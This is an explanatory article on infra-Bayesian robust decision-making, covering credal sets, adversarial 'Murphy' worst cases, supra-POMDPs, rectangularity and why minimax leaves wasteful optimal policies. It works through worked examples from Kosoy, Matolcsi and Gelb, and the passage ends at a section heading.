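# Robustly optimal policies for agents facing a set of possible environments, and trembling-hand limits

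## What does it mean for an agent to face a set of possible environments?

In robust decision-making, an agent knows only part of how its surroundings behave, so it considers a set of possible environments and assumes the true one is among them. A cautious agent then picks the policy whose worst result over the set is least bad, a rule known as minimax. This rule often leaves many policies tied, and some of them act foolishly when events go better than the worst case. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, suggested keeping only the policies that are limits of optimal policies for slightly noisy versions of the problem, as the noise goes to zero. She called these policies robustly optimal.

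The suggestion belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. Most of its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. The main change is that it uses sets of probability distributions where reinforcement learning uses single distributions.

### Histories, policies and loss

In each turn, the agent takes an action from a finite set A, and the environment returns an observation from a finite set O. A *history* is the record of actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions after every history. An *environment* is a rule that gives a probability distribution over the next observation after every history and action. Both rules can depend on the whole history, so a stove that burns only people who touched it yesterday counts as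 an environment. An environment is *oblivious* if its observations do not depend on the agent's actions, as when it returns a fixed sequence of observations.

A policy specifies a response to every possible history, including those that never occur. With two actions and two observations, there are 4¹⁰ histories of ten turns, a little over a million, and an actual run passes through only one of them.

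Each turn t brings a bounded loss ℓ(t), which depends on that turn's action and observation. David Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, adds the losses up with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

L_γ = (1 − γ) · [ℓ(0) + γ·ℓ(1) + γ²·ℓ(2) + …]

The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so a loss of 0.3 in every turn gives a total of 0.3. The first n turns carry a weight of 1 − γⁿ. The first ten turns therefore make up about 65% of the total weight when γ = 0.9, but less than 10% when γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the weight of any fixed number of early turns approaches 0, so the agent can run long experiments with little effect on its total loss.

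A policy π and an environment e together determine an expected loss. If the agent knew e, it would pick the policy with the smallest expected loss. In classical learning theory, the agent knows only a set of candidate environments, and the goal is to find a single policy whose expected loss in each candidate is close to the lowest possible there. The difference between the two losses is the policy's regret in that environment.

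### When the true environment is not on the list

This approach assumes that the true environment is among the candidates, which learning theorists call the realizable case. There are good reasons to think an agent in the real world is never in that case. Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, point out that a very general agent's environment is the entire world, which contains the agent itself and perhaps other, more complex agents. But the agent has to work with all its hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler than the agent.

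Kosoy gave a second reason in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), which is that an agent with a perfect model of itself could look up what the model predicts and do the opposite. A larger memory would not remove this obstacle. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, adds that because of the no-free-lunch theorems from statistics, no agent can treat all environments as equally possible in advance, or even all of them as possible.

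An agent can suffer the largest possible loss if the true environment is missing from its list of candidates, even when its policy does well on every candidate. Matolcsi gives an example in which action X always has a loss of 0 and action Y always has a loss of 1. Every candidate on the list is a *bandit*, an environment in which the chances of each observation depend only on the latest action. The policy plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X when the pattern breaks. In a bandit that produces 0 and 1 with equal chances, the pattern survives k observations with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the expected loss is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2). At γ = 0.99 that is about 0.02, and bandits with uneven chances raise it only slightly, so the policy has low regret in every environment on the list. But in an environment that always alternates between 0 and 1, the policy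 plays Y forever, for a total loss of 1.

Adding the alternating environment to the list would fix this one case. But Matolcsi's next example, which has a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 elsewhere, causes the same problem for a much broader list.

### Credal sets

An agent that cannot describe its whole environment may still know something about it. A *credal set* represents this partial knowledge as a closed convex set of probability distributions, any of which may be the right one. For an event that either happens or does not, the credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45, Kosoy's example in the interview.

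Filan asked her why the agent should not put a probability distribution over the members of the set and carry on as a Bayesian. Her answer used an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others may be anything. The credal set of all distributions under which every second bit is 0 captures this knowledge exactly and makes no predictions about the other bits. A weighted average over the set is a single distribution, which does make definite predictions about them. If the other bits follow a rule far too complex for the agent to compute, those predictions will be wrong in ways that the agent gave itself no means of discovering.

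The two conditions in the definition are mild. Convexity means that if two distributions are allowed, so is any mixture of them, such as choosing between them by a coin toss. Allowing mixtures never makes the worst case worse, because the expected loss of a mixture lies between those of its parts. Closedness guarantees that a worst distribution exists, so the expected loss has a maximum.

The rest of the definitions use Matolcsi's example of a bandit with credal sets, which has two actions and three observations. Action X gives observation 1 with a probability between 17% and 31%. Under action Y, all that is known is that observations 2 and 3 are equally likely. Observation 1 has a loss of 1, and the other two have a loss of 0. The worst-case expected loss for X is then 0.31. For Y it is 1, because observations 2 and 3 are also equally likely when both have probability 0, which makes observation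 1 certain.

### Laws, Murphy and regret

A hypothesis of this kind is called a *law*. It allows a set of environments instead of specifying a single one. The bandit above is a law because it allows both an environment in which X gives observation 1 exactly 20% of the time and one in which that chance drifts between 17% and 31% from turn to turn by an unknown rule.

To evaluate a policy under a law, infra-Bayesians imagine an adversary called *Murphy*, who knows the policy and picks the worst environment that the law allows. The policy's worst-case expected loss under a law Λ is therefore

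E_Λ(π) = the maximum, over all environments e that Λ allows, of the expected loss of π in e.

Murphy, the adversary, is only a device for computing a guarantee. If the true environment is among those that the law allows, the agent's expected loss cannot exceed E_Λ(π), and it will usually be lower.

Matolcsi stresses that Murphy may hold back for some turns if that teaches the agent a wrong lesson and leaves it open to greater harm later. A policy that learns from experience has to withstand this strategy too.

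*Regret* under a law compares a policy with the best achievable worst case:

R(π, Λ) = E_Λ(π) − the smallest value of E_Λ over all policies.

In the bandit, always playing X has a worst-case loss of 0.31. No policy does better, since Murphy can impose a loss of at least 0.31 every turn. So always playing X has regret 0, always playing Y has regret 0.69, and choosing between them with a fair coin every turn has regret 0.345.

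A policy can have zero regret under a law that allows two environments even though it has positive regret in each of them. Matolcsi describes a pair of environments with an irreversible first move. In one, X leads to "Heaven", with the lowest possible loss in every later turn, and any other move leads to "Hell", with the highest. In the other, the two outcomes are swapped. If those losses are 0 and 1 and the first turn has no loss, any policy has a regret of at least γ/2 in one of the two environments. Under a single law that allows both, where Murphy must fix the environment before the first move, tossing a coin guarantees an expected loss of γ/2. No policy guarantees less, so the coin-tossing policy has regret 0 under the law.

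The timing proviso matters because if Murphy can wait until the agent has moved, either action leads to Hell and the worst case is γ for every policy. Strictly speaking, that is a different law, since it allows an environment in which both actions lead to Hell. Robust POMDPs, which are closely related to these models, have a similar sensitivity. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) shows that different assumptions about their uncertainty sets lead to different optimal policies and values. Using a coin also assumes a source of random bits that the rest of the environment can neither observe nor influence except through the agent's action. Partly for this reason, Diffractor and Kosoy worked with deterministic policies throughout.

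*Maximal ignorance*, written ⊤, is the law that allows every environment, the opposite extreme from a fully specified environment. With the losses of the bandit example, Murphy under ⊤ produces observation 1 in every turn, so every policy has a worst-case loss of 1 and a regret of 0.

### Supra-POMDPs

A law can allow infinitely many environments, so it needs a compact description. A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) is the usual description of a single environment. It has a set of hidden states, a rule giving the probabilities of the next state from the current state and action, and a map from states to observations. A *supra-POMDP* keeps this structure but replaces the transition probabilities with credal sets. A credal set can also describe uncertainty about the starting state.

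*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the idea with a population of Sumatran tigers that is either extant or extinct. Each year a conservation group can manage the population, which gives a 6% chance of extinction, or do nothing, which gives a chance between 8% and 20%, depending on how well the subpopulations are connected. The group can see the state, so Gelb calls the model a supra-MDP. If the group saw only indirect evidence, such as tracks, the model would be a supra-POMDP.

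Although the credal set depends only on the current state and action, Murphy's choice from it may depend on the entire history. In one allowed environment, the chance of extinction without management is 8% in the first year and 20% in the second, and in another the order is reversed. Across all allowed environments, the total chance of extinction over two years without management ranges from about 15% to 36%. Maximal ignorance can also be expressed in this form, by using the observations as the states and allowing every transition to follow any distribution.

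Gelb also proves that any law in the credal-set setting can be rewritten as a supra-POMDP and recovered from it unchanged. In her construction, each state consists of an environment and the history so far. Murphy picks the environment at the start, and after that the transitions follow ordinary probabilities. The resulting state space is enormous, so the proof shows that the rewriting is possible but doesn't give a practical way to do it.

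Similar adversaries appear outside infra-Bayesianism. *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* treats robust POMDPs as a game between an agent and "nature", which chooses the dynamics adversarially. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* considers a finite set of POMDPs, which might arise when several experts disagree about how to model a problem, and looks for a single policy with the best worst-case performance across the set.

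The names have changed. Matolcsi wrote "infra-POMDP" in 2023, Kosoy wrote "ultra-POMDP" in her comment on his post, and Gelb's 2025 texts use "supra-POMDP". In a footnote about bandits, Gelb explains that "infra" goes with the lowest expected reward and "supra" with the highest expected loss. Related terms also moved from "ultra" to "supra". What *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023) calls an ultracontribution is essentially what Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) calls a supracontribution, a more general object than a credal set. Gelb's text also extends "law" and "supra-POMDP" to this more general case. Here, both terms are used only for the case with credal sets.

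### Several true hypotheses at once

In a classical list of candidate environments, only one candidate is true. But several laws can be true at once, because a law is true if it allows the true environment, and one environment can satisfy many laws.

One law is a *refinement* of another if every environment it allows is also allowed by the other. Let P be the bandit law again, and let Q be P with the further condition that action Y gives observations 2 and 3 with a probability of exactly one half each. Q refines P, and both refine ⊤. If X actually gives observation 1 in 22% of cases and Y splits evenly between 2 and 3, then all three laws are true and no amount of data will refute any of them, but Q rules out the most environments and ⊤ the fewest.

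Gelb uses the same relation in the other direction. Merging states of a large decision process gives a coarser supra-MDP, which is true whenever the original is. Any bound on a policy's loss in the coarse model therefore also holds for the detailed one, without the agent having to learn the details.

A refinement leaves Murphy with fewer options, so a policy's worst-case loss can only fall or stay the same. The worst-case loss of always playing Y falls from 1 under P to 0 under Q, while that of always playing X stays at 0.31. Regret can rise or fall, because the lowest achievable worst-case loss can fall too. For example, the regret of always playing X rises from 0 under P to 0.31 under Q.

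### Where the proposal comes from

Matolcsi published his post on the forum LessWrong on 28 February 2023, according to the forum's *Infra-Bayesianism* page. He wanted to know what infra-Bayesian learning theory can prove about an agent's behaviour in general environments, and judged the available guarantees "pretty weak". He objected that even if an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, there may be no guarantee that it won't touch the stove again after a run of good luck that none of its laws explains.

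In the comments, Kosoy accepted that a bound on regret does not exclude this, but she argued that a natural learning algorithm picks a plausible-looking hypothesis and follows the policy that is optimal for it. Such an algorithm, she said, has no reason to touch the stove unless some plausible hypothesis makes that worthwhile. The argument assumes that the optimal policy it follows is a "reasonable" one, and robust optimality was her attempt to say what "reasonable" means. She defined it in a single sentence, using added noise, and proposed requiring a learning algorithm to converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis. She withdrew the requirement in a follow-up comment, noting that a law and its refinement can both be true and that in general no policy is optimal for both.

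## Which policy counts as optimal against a set of environments?

Kosoy's proposal chooses among policies that are already optimal for a law, so it depends on what "optimal" means when the law allows many environments. Under the minimax rule, a policy is *optimal* for a law Λ if no other policy has a smaller worst-case expected loss E_Λ, or equivalently if its regret is 0. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that such a policy exists for processes with finitely many states and actions. This needs proof because there are infinitely many policies. Discounting makes the distant future negligible, so a small enough change to a policy has only a small effect on its expected loss in any one environment. The set of policies is also compact, so any sequence of ever better policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy. Together, these two facts guarantee that an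 optimal policy exists.

### Where the rule comes from

In a 1989 paper on maxmin expected utility, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. The preferences are between "acts", each of which gives a lottery over outcomes for every possible state of nature. The paper's main theorem is that the preferences meet five conditions exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks every act by

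the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected value of u under P.

A sixth condition, that the person is not indifferent between all acts, makes C unique. If losses replace utilities, maximizing the minimum becomes minimizing the maximum. A policy is roughly an act in this sense, with environments as the states of nature.

Three of the five conditions are routine. The ranking must be complete and consistent, it must have no sudden jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. Daniel Ellsberg's urn helps explain the other two. It holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3. A bet on blue wins with an unknown probability between 0 and 2/3, so a cautious person prefers red.

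If a fair coin decides whether the person keeps the chosen bet or has to swap it for a bet on green, the cautious person now prefers blue, because red mixed with green wins with probability at least 1/6, while blue mixed with green wins with probability exactly 1/3. Classical expected utility theory rules out this reversal, because its independence axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their order unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same outcome in every state of nature, and so cannot serve as a hedge. Their remaining condition, uncertainty aversion, is that if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. In the urn, blue and green each have a worst-case winning probability of 0, but a coin toss between them is a hedge that wins with probability 1/3.

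The theorem doesn't determine how large C should be. A Bayesian, whose C contains a single distribution, meets all five conditions too.

In operations research, the set usually comes from data. Satia and Lave studied Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973, but the field only became active in the mid-2000s. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) addresses the problem that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are often estimated inaccurately. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002 report; journal version 2005) allows every distribution within a distance of the observed frequencies that the analyst sets so that the true distribution falls inside with, say, 95% probability. This distance is inversely proportional to the number of observations,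 so the set shrinks as data accumulate.

### The order of play

Murphy picks the environment after the agent commits to a policy. An environment specifies a response to every history, so the worst case is the same if he instead chooses each response as the history unfolds. If the policy is random, he knows the probabilities but not the results of future coin tosses.

Murphy never does worse by moving second, and sometimes he does better. In the example with Heaven and Hell, if he had to announce one of the two environments before the agent moved, the agent would always reach Heaven. If he only had to announce the odds of each, he could choose even odds, and the agent's expected loss would be γ/2, the same as when it moves first and tosses a coin.

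It also matters whether Murphy can see the agent's current action before he chooses the next state. The adversary in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) can, as can Murphy in a supra-MDP. The agent then gains nothing from randomising, but randomising sometimes helps if Murphy must fix his responses to all actions in advance. In an example of Grand-Clément's with γ = 1/2, the best policy plays one of two actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%.

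### Working backwards

In a supra-MDP with a fixed number of turns, the agent can find an optimal policy by starting at the end. In the final turn N no future remains, so the cost C(s, N) of being in state s is just the smallest loss available there. For every earlier turn n,

C(s, n) = min over actions a of [L(s, a) + γ · max over θ in T(s, a) of the expected value of C(s′, n + 1)].

Here L(s, a) is the loss in the current turn, T(s, a) is the credal set for the next state, and s′ is a next state drawn from the distribution θ that Murphy picks. The optimal policy takes the action that achieves the minimum. C omits the total loss's constant factor (1 − γ), which does not affect the ranking of policies.

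The recursion works because Murphy's choice in one turn doesn't limit his choices in later turns. Whatever state comes next, he can still impose its worst-case loss from there on, so his best move is to choose the distribution that makes this loss highest on average. Because the average is linear in the probabilities, he needs to consider only the corners of the credal set, which for an interval are its two endpoints.

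The recursion in Gelb's post on supra-MDPs omits the immediate loss L(s, a) and the discount factor γ. Taken literally, it counts only the loss in the final turn, although the post's stated goal is to minimise the discounted total loss. Iyengar's recursion includes the immediate reward inside the expectation, so the reward can also depend on the next state.

The missing term makes a difference in the tiger example. Gelb gives it no losses, so suppose for illustration that each turn with an extinct population has a loss of 1 and each turn of management has a loss of 0.1. With one transition to go and no discounting, the worst-case costs are:

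- managing: 0.1 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.16
- doing nothing: 0 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.20

Managing is therefore optimal. If the recursion left out the immediate loss, it would compare 0.06 with 0.20 and select managing however large managing's immediate loss was. For example, if that loss were 0.5, managing would have a total loss of 0.56, but the shortened recursion would still select it.

Only the upper end of the interval affects the decision. A Bayesian who considered every extinction probability between 0.08 and 0.20 equally likely would use the average, 0.14, and do nothing.

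One turn earlier, extinction costs more because it lasts for two turns. Managing now costs 0.1 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.16, or about 0.37, and doing nothing costs 0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 0.16, or about 0.53. In the final turn, management achieves nothing because there is no later turn for it to affect. So the optimal action depends on the state and the number of turns left, but not on the rest of the history.

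### Stationary policies and stochastic games

If the process never ends, the number of turns left is always the same. The cost then depends only on the state, and it solves the equation

V(s) = min over a of [L(s, a) + γ · max over θ in T(s, a) of the expected value of V(s′)].

Iyengar proves the corresponding equation for rewards and shows how to solve it. The agent starts from any guess for V, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, fifty rounds reduce it to at most about half a percent of its original size. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states and 10 actions, the robust and ordinary methods both needed a little over 150 rounds, but the worst-case calculation made the robust rounds take almost twice as long.

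A policy is *stationary* if its action depends only on the current state. Gelb proves that every supra-MDP with an infinite horizon and geometric discounting has a stationary optimal policy. Gelb starts with any optimal policy and changes it so that, at some time, the agent switches to the policy that is optimal from its current state. This change never raises the worst-case loss, and repeating it removes the dependence on history.

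For the tigers, with γ = 0.9 and the factor (1 − γ) restored, the worst-case loss is about 0.42 for managing every year and about 0.64 for never managing. With the same illustrative losses, managing is better when γ is above 5/11. Below that, the agent gives too little weight to later years for protection now to be worthwhile.

If the agent's policy is stationary, Murphy gains nothing by varying his choices with the history. Iyengar shows that he can do just as much damage using the same transition probabilities at every visit to a state. But an agent that faces fixed, unknown transition probabilities can often do better than any stationary policy by learning them.

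Gelb also describes a supra-MDP as a zero-sum stochastic game, in which two players move through a set of states and one player's loss is the other's gain. The agent picks an action, and Murphy then picks the distribution of the next state from the credal set for that action. In the tiger game, when the group does nothing, Murphy needs to choose only between an extinction chance of 8% and one of 20%. Treating the problem as a game lets researchers apply results about learning to play unknown games. Gelb says that Murphy maximises the expected loss in the next turn alone, but to maximise the total loss, Murphy has to consider the whole future cost V(s′) and sometimes accept a smaller loss now for a larger one later.

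### Rectangularity

The recursion relies on Murphy choosing separately in each state. Researchers call this property *rectangularity*, a term that Shapiro (2014) credits to Epstein and Schneider. If Murphy can choose a probability p between 0 and 1 in one state and, independently, a probability q between 0 and 1 in another, the allowed pairs fill a square. If p and q must be equal, the allowed pairs form only the square's diagonal, and the set is not rectangular. A supra-MDP is rectangular because its credal set depends only on the current state and action.

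Iyengar shows how the assumption can fail with a version of Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. An agent bets on red, which wins with probability 1/3. Someone draws a ball, tells the agent whether it is green, and reveals its exact colour one step later. The chance that the ball is not green could be as low as 1/3, if all 60 unknown balls are green. If it is not green, the chance that it is red could also be as low as 1/3, if all 60 are blue. A step-by-step calculation multiplies these two worst cases and values the bet at 1/9, even though the 60 balls cannot be all green and all blue at once.

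When two states share an unknown probability, working backwards can also pick the wrong policy. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a process starts in state s₀ or s₁ with equal chances, and only the first action counts. The agent does not know the probability p, which is the same in both states. In s₀, the better action has an expected gain of 1 − p, and the other always loses 1. In s₁, a safe action gains nothing, and a risky one has an expected gain of 2p − 1.

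For s₁ alone, the safe action is best, because the risky one loses 1 if p = 0. But a policy that plays safe in s₁ guarantees no overall gain, since the gain in s₀ is zero if p = 1. Tossing a coin between the two actions in s₁ is better. The overall expected gain is then ½(1 − p) + ¼(2p − 1), which equals ¼ for every p because the changes in the two terms cancel. Yet once the agent is in s₁, tossing the coin risks an expected loss of ½, so the plan that was best beforehand is now worse than playing safe. Grand-Clément concludes that, without rectangularity, there may be no policy that is optimal for all starting distributions.

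Rectangularity over time matters too. Suppose one of two actions always leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, after which the process returns to the start. The agent doesn't know which action is good, and Murphy chooses this once and can't change it later. At γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy tosses a coin at every visit and guarantees an expected discounted total of about 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin only on the first visit, then always uses the action shown to be good, guarantees 4.29. An agent that knew the good action from the start would get 4.74.

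This advantage disappears if Murphy can choose any fixed probability p, not just 0 or 1, that the first action leads to the good state, with 1 − p for the second. At p = ½ both actions are equally good, so there is nothing to learn and the guarantee falls back to 2.37. This is consistent with the claim that allowing mixtures never makes the worst case worse. That claim is about mixtures of whole environments, where a single coin toss at the start decides which environment the agent faces throughout. Setting p = ½ is not such a mixture, because it amounts to a new coin toss at every visit.

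A law can allow a probability that is fixed but unknown. A supra-MDP cannot represent such a law if its states are just what the agent observes, but a supra-POMDP can include the probability in its hidden state. The recursion and the theorem about stationary policies therefore cover only some laws. Under the others, the agent may need to remember what has happened to act optimally.

Losing rectangularity can also make the worst case hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that even for one fixed policy, deciding whether its worst-case value falls below a given threshold can be NP-hard. In his proof, the agent gets a reward whenever it visits a particular place on a map, and an adversary chooses the route under constraints that link all the places. To minimize the reward, the adversary must find a tour that visits every place once, which is known to be a hard problem. He also proves that when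 the set of allowed transition probabilities is closed, convex and rectangular, stationary policies are optimal and it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary moves first.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the application. Iyengar suggests it may suit a road network, where conditions can change before a driver returns to the same junction. Traffic in a data network returns to the same node much sooner, so the unknown delays there may not have changed.

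### Is worst-case reasoning too gloomy?

One reader of the infra-Bayesianism sequence objected that the worst case can be arbitrarily far from the average one. A person's worst case is a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses a plan by how well it does in that event. The reader added that an agent without an average case may not have a true worst case either, because the real environment might lie outside every hypothesis it considers.

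Kosoy's reply is that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many laws and assumes the worst only within each of them. If law Λᵢ has weight wᵢ, the agent picks the policy with the smallest value of

w₁·E_Λ₁(π) + w₂·E_Λ₂(π) + …

One of these laws can limit the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this law will plan accordingly. Murphy can then choose only what the agent cannot learn.

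The weights can change a decision. Suppose the conservation group has a second law, under which the extinction chance without management is at most 10%, and gives it weight w. With one transition left, managing has a loss of 0.16 under both laws. Doing nothing has a loss of 0.10·w + 0.20·(1 − w), which is less than 0.16 when w is above 0.4.

Kosoy also argued that an "average case" depends on assumptions of its own. A Bayesian agent with limited computing power needs a prior it can compute. She thinks that to justify such a prior, the agent would have to believe that the whole universe is simple and takes little computation to simulate, which she considers false. The infra-Bayesian version assumes only that the universe has some simple, easy-to-compute properties that an agent can exploit.

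This answers the stroke example if the prior gives enough weight to a suitable law. It helps less when no law narrows the uncertainty. If the conservation group knows only the original interval, it will manage the tigers, at a loss of 0.16, even when the true extinction chance is 0.08 and doing nothing would have meant a loss of only 0.08.

In practice, the performance lost by using a robust policy varies from problem to problem. In Iyengar's simulations of finite-horizon problems, robust policies built for 95% confidence did about 15% worse than ordinary ones when the estimated probabilities were exactly right, but more than two and a half times as well in the worst case. He thought this might be because the policies chose different actions in only a few critical states, and he called the experiments preliminary.

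## Why do the optimal policies include foolish ones?

The minimax rule ranks policies only by their worst-case loss, so a policy can incur needless losses in milder cases and still tie for the best. In an example from Kosoy's comment, the agent takes action a or b each turn and then observes p or q. Observing q adds a loss of 1 and taking b adds a loss of 0.1, while p and a add none. The total loss for a turn therefore ranges from 0 (a, then p) to 1.1 (b, then q).

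### Two policies under maximal ignorance

The law is maximal ignorance, ⊤, so Murphy can show either observation at any time. Kosoy compares two policies:

- π* takes a in every turn.
- π′ takes b in any turn right after it has seen p, and a in every other turn.

No policy can guarantee a total loss below 1, because Murphy can show q in every turn. The loss of π* is at most 1 in any turn, so its worst-case loss is exactly 1 and it is optimal.

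A single turn can cost π′ as much as 1.1, but only after a turn in which the agent saw p and saved 1. Let f be the discounted share of turns with p, that is, (1 − γ) times the sum of γᵗ over all turns t in which the agent sees p. Each p saves 1 in its own turn and makes π′ pay 0.1 in the next, when losses weigh γ times as much. Therefore:

- loss of π* = 1 − f
- loss of π′ = 1 − f + 0.1·γ·f = 1 − (1 − 0.1γ)·f

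Both losses are highest when f = 0, so Murphy does the most harm to either policy by showing q forever. π′ therefore has the same worst-case loss, 1, and is also optimal.

The two policies differ when events go better than that. With γ = 0.99, their total losses in three oblivious environments are:

| Observations | π* | π′ |
|---|---|---|
| q in every turn | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| p and q in alternation, starting with p | 0.497 | 0.547 |
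| p in every turn | 0.000 | 0.099 |

In an oblivious environment, b has no effect on later observations, so π′ gets nothing for the extra loss.

In her comment, Kosoy calls π′ optimal "for γ sufficiently large", but the calculation above holds for every γ between 0 and 1. Her wording could also describe a policy that takes b forever once it has seen a single p. That policy is optimal only if γ is small enough. Murphy can show p in the first turn and q from then on, for a total loss of 1.1γ, which is more than 1 when γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. At γ = 0.99, the policy's worst-case loss is 1.089. Perhaps Kosoy mentioned large γ only because the learning theory is mostly about agents with γ near 1.

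### How much the minimax rule leaves open

In the example, optimality sets the same limit of 1 on expected loss in every environment, however mild. The agent's actions after a given history affect its expected loss only in environments that can produce that history. If Murphy has to give up a lot of expected loss to produce it, the agent can act badly afterwards and still stay within the limit.

Under ⊤, every optimal policy takes a as long as the agent has always taken a and always seen q, because any chance of taking b there would raise the loss above 1. After any other history, at least one optimal policy takes b. So the minimax rule determines the next action after only one of the million or so possible ten-turn histories.

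An optimal policy can be far more wasteful than π′. Suppose each p allows the agent ten later uses of b, and the agent takes b whenever it has any of these uses left. Ten uses of b add 1 to the loss before discounting, and slightly less after discounting, because they all come later than the p that saved 1. The total loss therefore never exceeds 1, and the policy is optimal for every γ. If p and q are equally likely in every turn, this agent takes b almost all the time. With γ near 1 it loses about 0.6, while always taking a would lose 0.5.

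Working backwards, as the recursion for supra-MDPs does, would not produce either of these policies, because it picks the best action in every state, including states that Murphy would avoid. But this method finds one optimal policy, and the others also meet the definition of optimality.

Players of zero-sum games use the same freedom to profit from weak opponents. In poker, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, and "safe opponent exploitation" means profiting from an opponent's mistakes without giving up that guarantee. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) extends the idea to approximate equilibria, because current methods cannot compute exact ones for games as large as no-limit Texas hold'em. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) defines the set of all strategies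 whose worst case is within a chosen margin of a reference strategy's guarantee. If the reference strategy is optimal and the margin is zero, this is the set of optimal strategies. A good player picks the one that earns the most from a weak opponent, but the minimax rule alone ranks it no higher than one that fails to profit from the opponent's mistakes.

### The hot stove

In Matolcsi's story of the hot stove, an agent with this problem has burned its hand often enough to learn that the stove always burns. Today it is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, as it expects in a world run by Murphy, who is bent on harm. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to lure it to the stove and keeps away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, so Murphy would not have allowed both just to cause one. The agent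 has no plan for such a day, and it celebrates by touching the stove.

Matolcsi admits that the story is "somewhat unfair", because it requires more good luck than any of the agent's laws can explain. He also distinguishes the story from exploration. Every learner has to try things out and will sometimes burn its hand, but this agent has already learned about the stove (a premise Kosoy later questioned). When the weather changes, the agent is no longer guaranteed to avoid the stove.

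The guarantee fails because of the way the theory measures regret. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study bandits with credal sets and define the regret over T rounds as

R = T·V* − the expected total reward,

where V* is the best worst-case reward per round under the true law. If Murphy is kinder than he has to be, the learner's reward goes up but the benchmark T·V* stays the same. In the example with p and q, V* under ⊤ is −1. If the two observations come up equally often and the learner takes b in every round, its total reward is −0.6T and its regret is −0.4T. An upper bound on regret therefore does nothing to stop it. A learner can't count on such luck in advance, but it can wait until the luck arrives and then waste it, like the agent that saves up credit.

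Adversarial bandits, where rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, usually have a stricter benchmark, the total reward of the best single action in hindsight. With the same observations, always taking a would have earned 0.1T more, so the learner that always takes b has a regret of 0.1T. Good algorithms for two actions keep this regret to the order of √T, so they take b in a shrinking share of the rounds as T grows.

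Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, accepts a "weaker notion of regret" in exchange for weaker assumptions. In one of her examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and a small change in one light may suddenly send many of them to the other destination. Only the expected total number of trips is stable. The hindsight benchmark would require the results to depend on the timing in some regular way, which they may not do here. The city can still learn the stable total and find a setting with the best worst case.

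### The alternating sequence

Matolcsi also asked whether using sets of distributions would prevent the classical agent's failure, in which it keeps taking a high-loss action as long as its observations alternate. For this version, he multiplies the losses in the p and q example by ten. The agent takes b as long as it sees p, q, p, q and so on (he writes 010101), and switches permanently to a when the pattern breaks. Action b is *dominated*, meaning that another action has a lower loss whatever the agent observes. The agent's hypotheses are *infra-bandits*, his name for bandits with credal sets. His calculation assumes that the probability of q lies in the same range, from l to u, whichever action the agent takes.

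If u is at most 0.99, the pattern soon breaks. Even with Murphy's help, it survives 2k turns with a probability of at most 0.99ᵏ, so b adds at most

0.1 · (1 − γ²) / (1 − 0.99γ²)

to the total loss. This bound is about 0.067 at γ = 0.99 and 0.002 at γ = 0.9999. If u is above 0.99, Murphy may be able to keep the pattern going for a long time, but he has no reason to. Alternation costs the agent an average of 0.6 per turn, and showing q as often as possible costs it more than 0.99. The policy therefore has low regret under all these laws when γ is near 1. But if the environment really does alternate, the agent takes b forever.

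The argument does not cover infra-bandits in which the agent's action affects how likely q can be. If a limits the chance of q to 30% and b does not limit it at all, Murphy does better by keeping up the pattern, because the agent then loses 0.6 per turn instead of 0.3. If b prevents q entirely, switching to a for good is itself a serious mistake.

Two changes to the policy make the example work for every infra-bandit. First, while the pattern lasts, the agent takes a in turns whose number is a perfect square (0, 1, 4, 9 and so on) and b in all other turns. Second, when the pattern breaks, the agent starts a learning algorithm that has low regret on infra-bandits. Matolcsi describes one that takes the action with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others less and less often.

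Square numbers are alternately even and odd, so the pattern can last only if both actions keep producing q on schedule. If the law keeps the chance of q below 1 for either action, the pattern soon breaks and the learning algorithm takes over. Otherwise, no policy can guarantee a loss below 1 per turn, and the agent loses much less than that from alternation. Either way, the regret goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. In an alternating environment, the agent still takes the dominated action on almost every turn.

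### Laws that explain good luck

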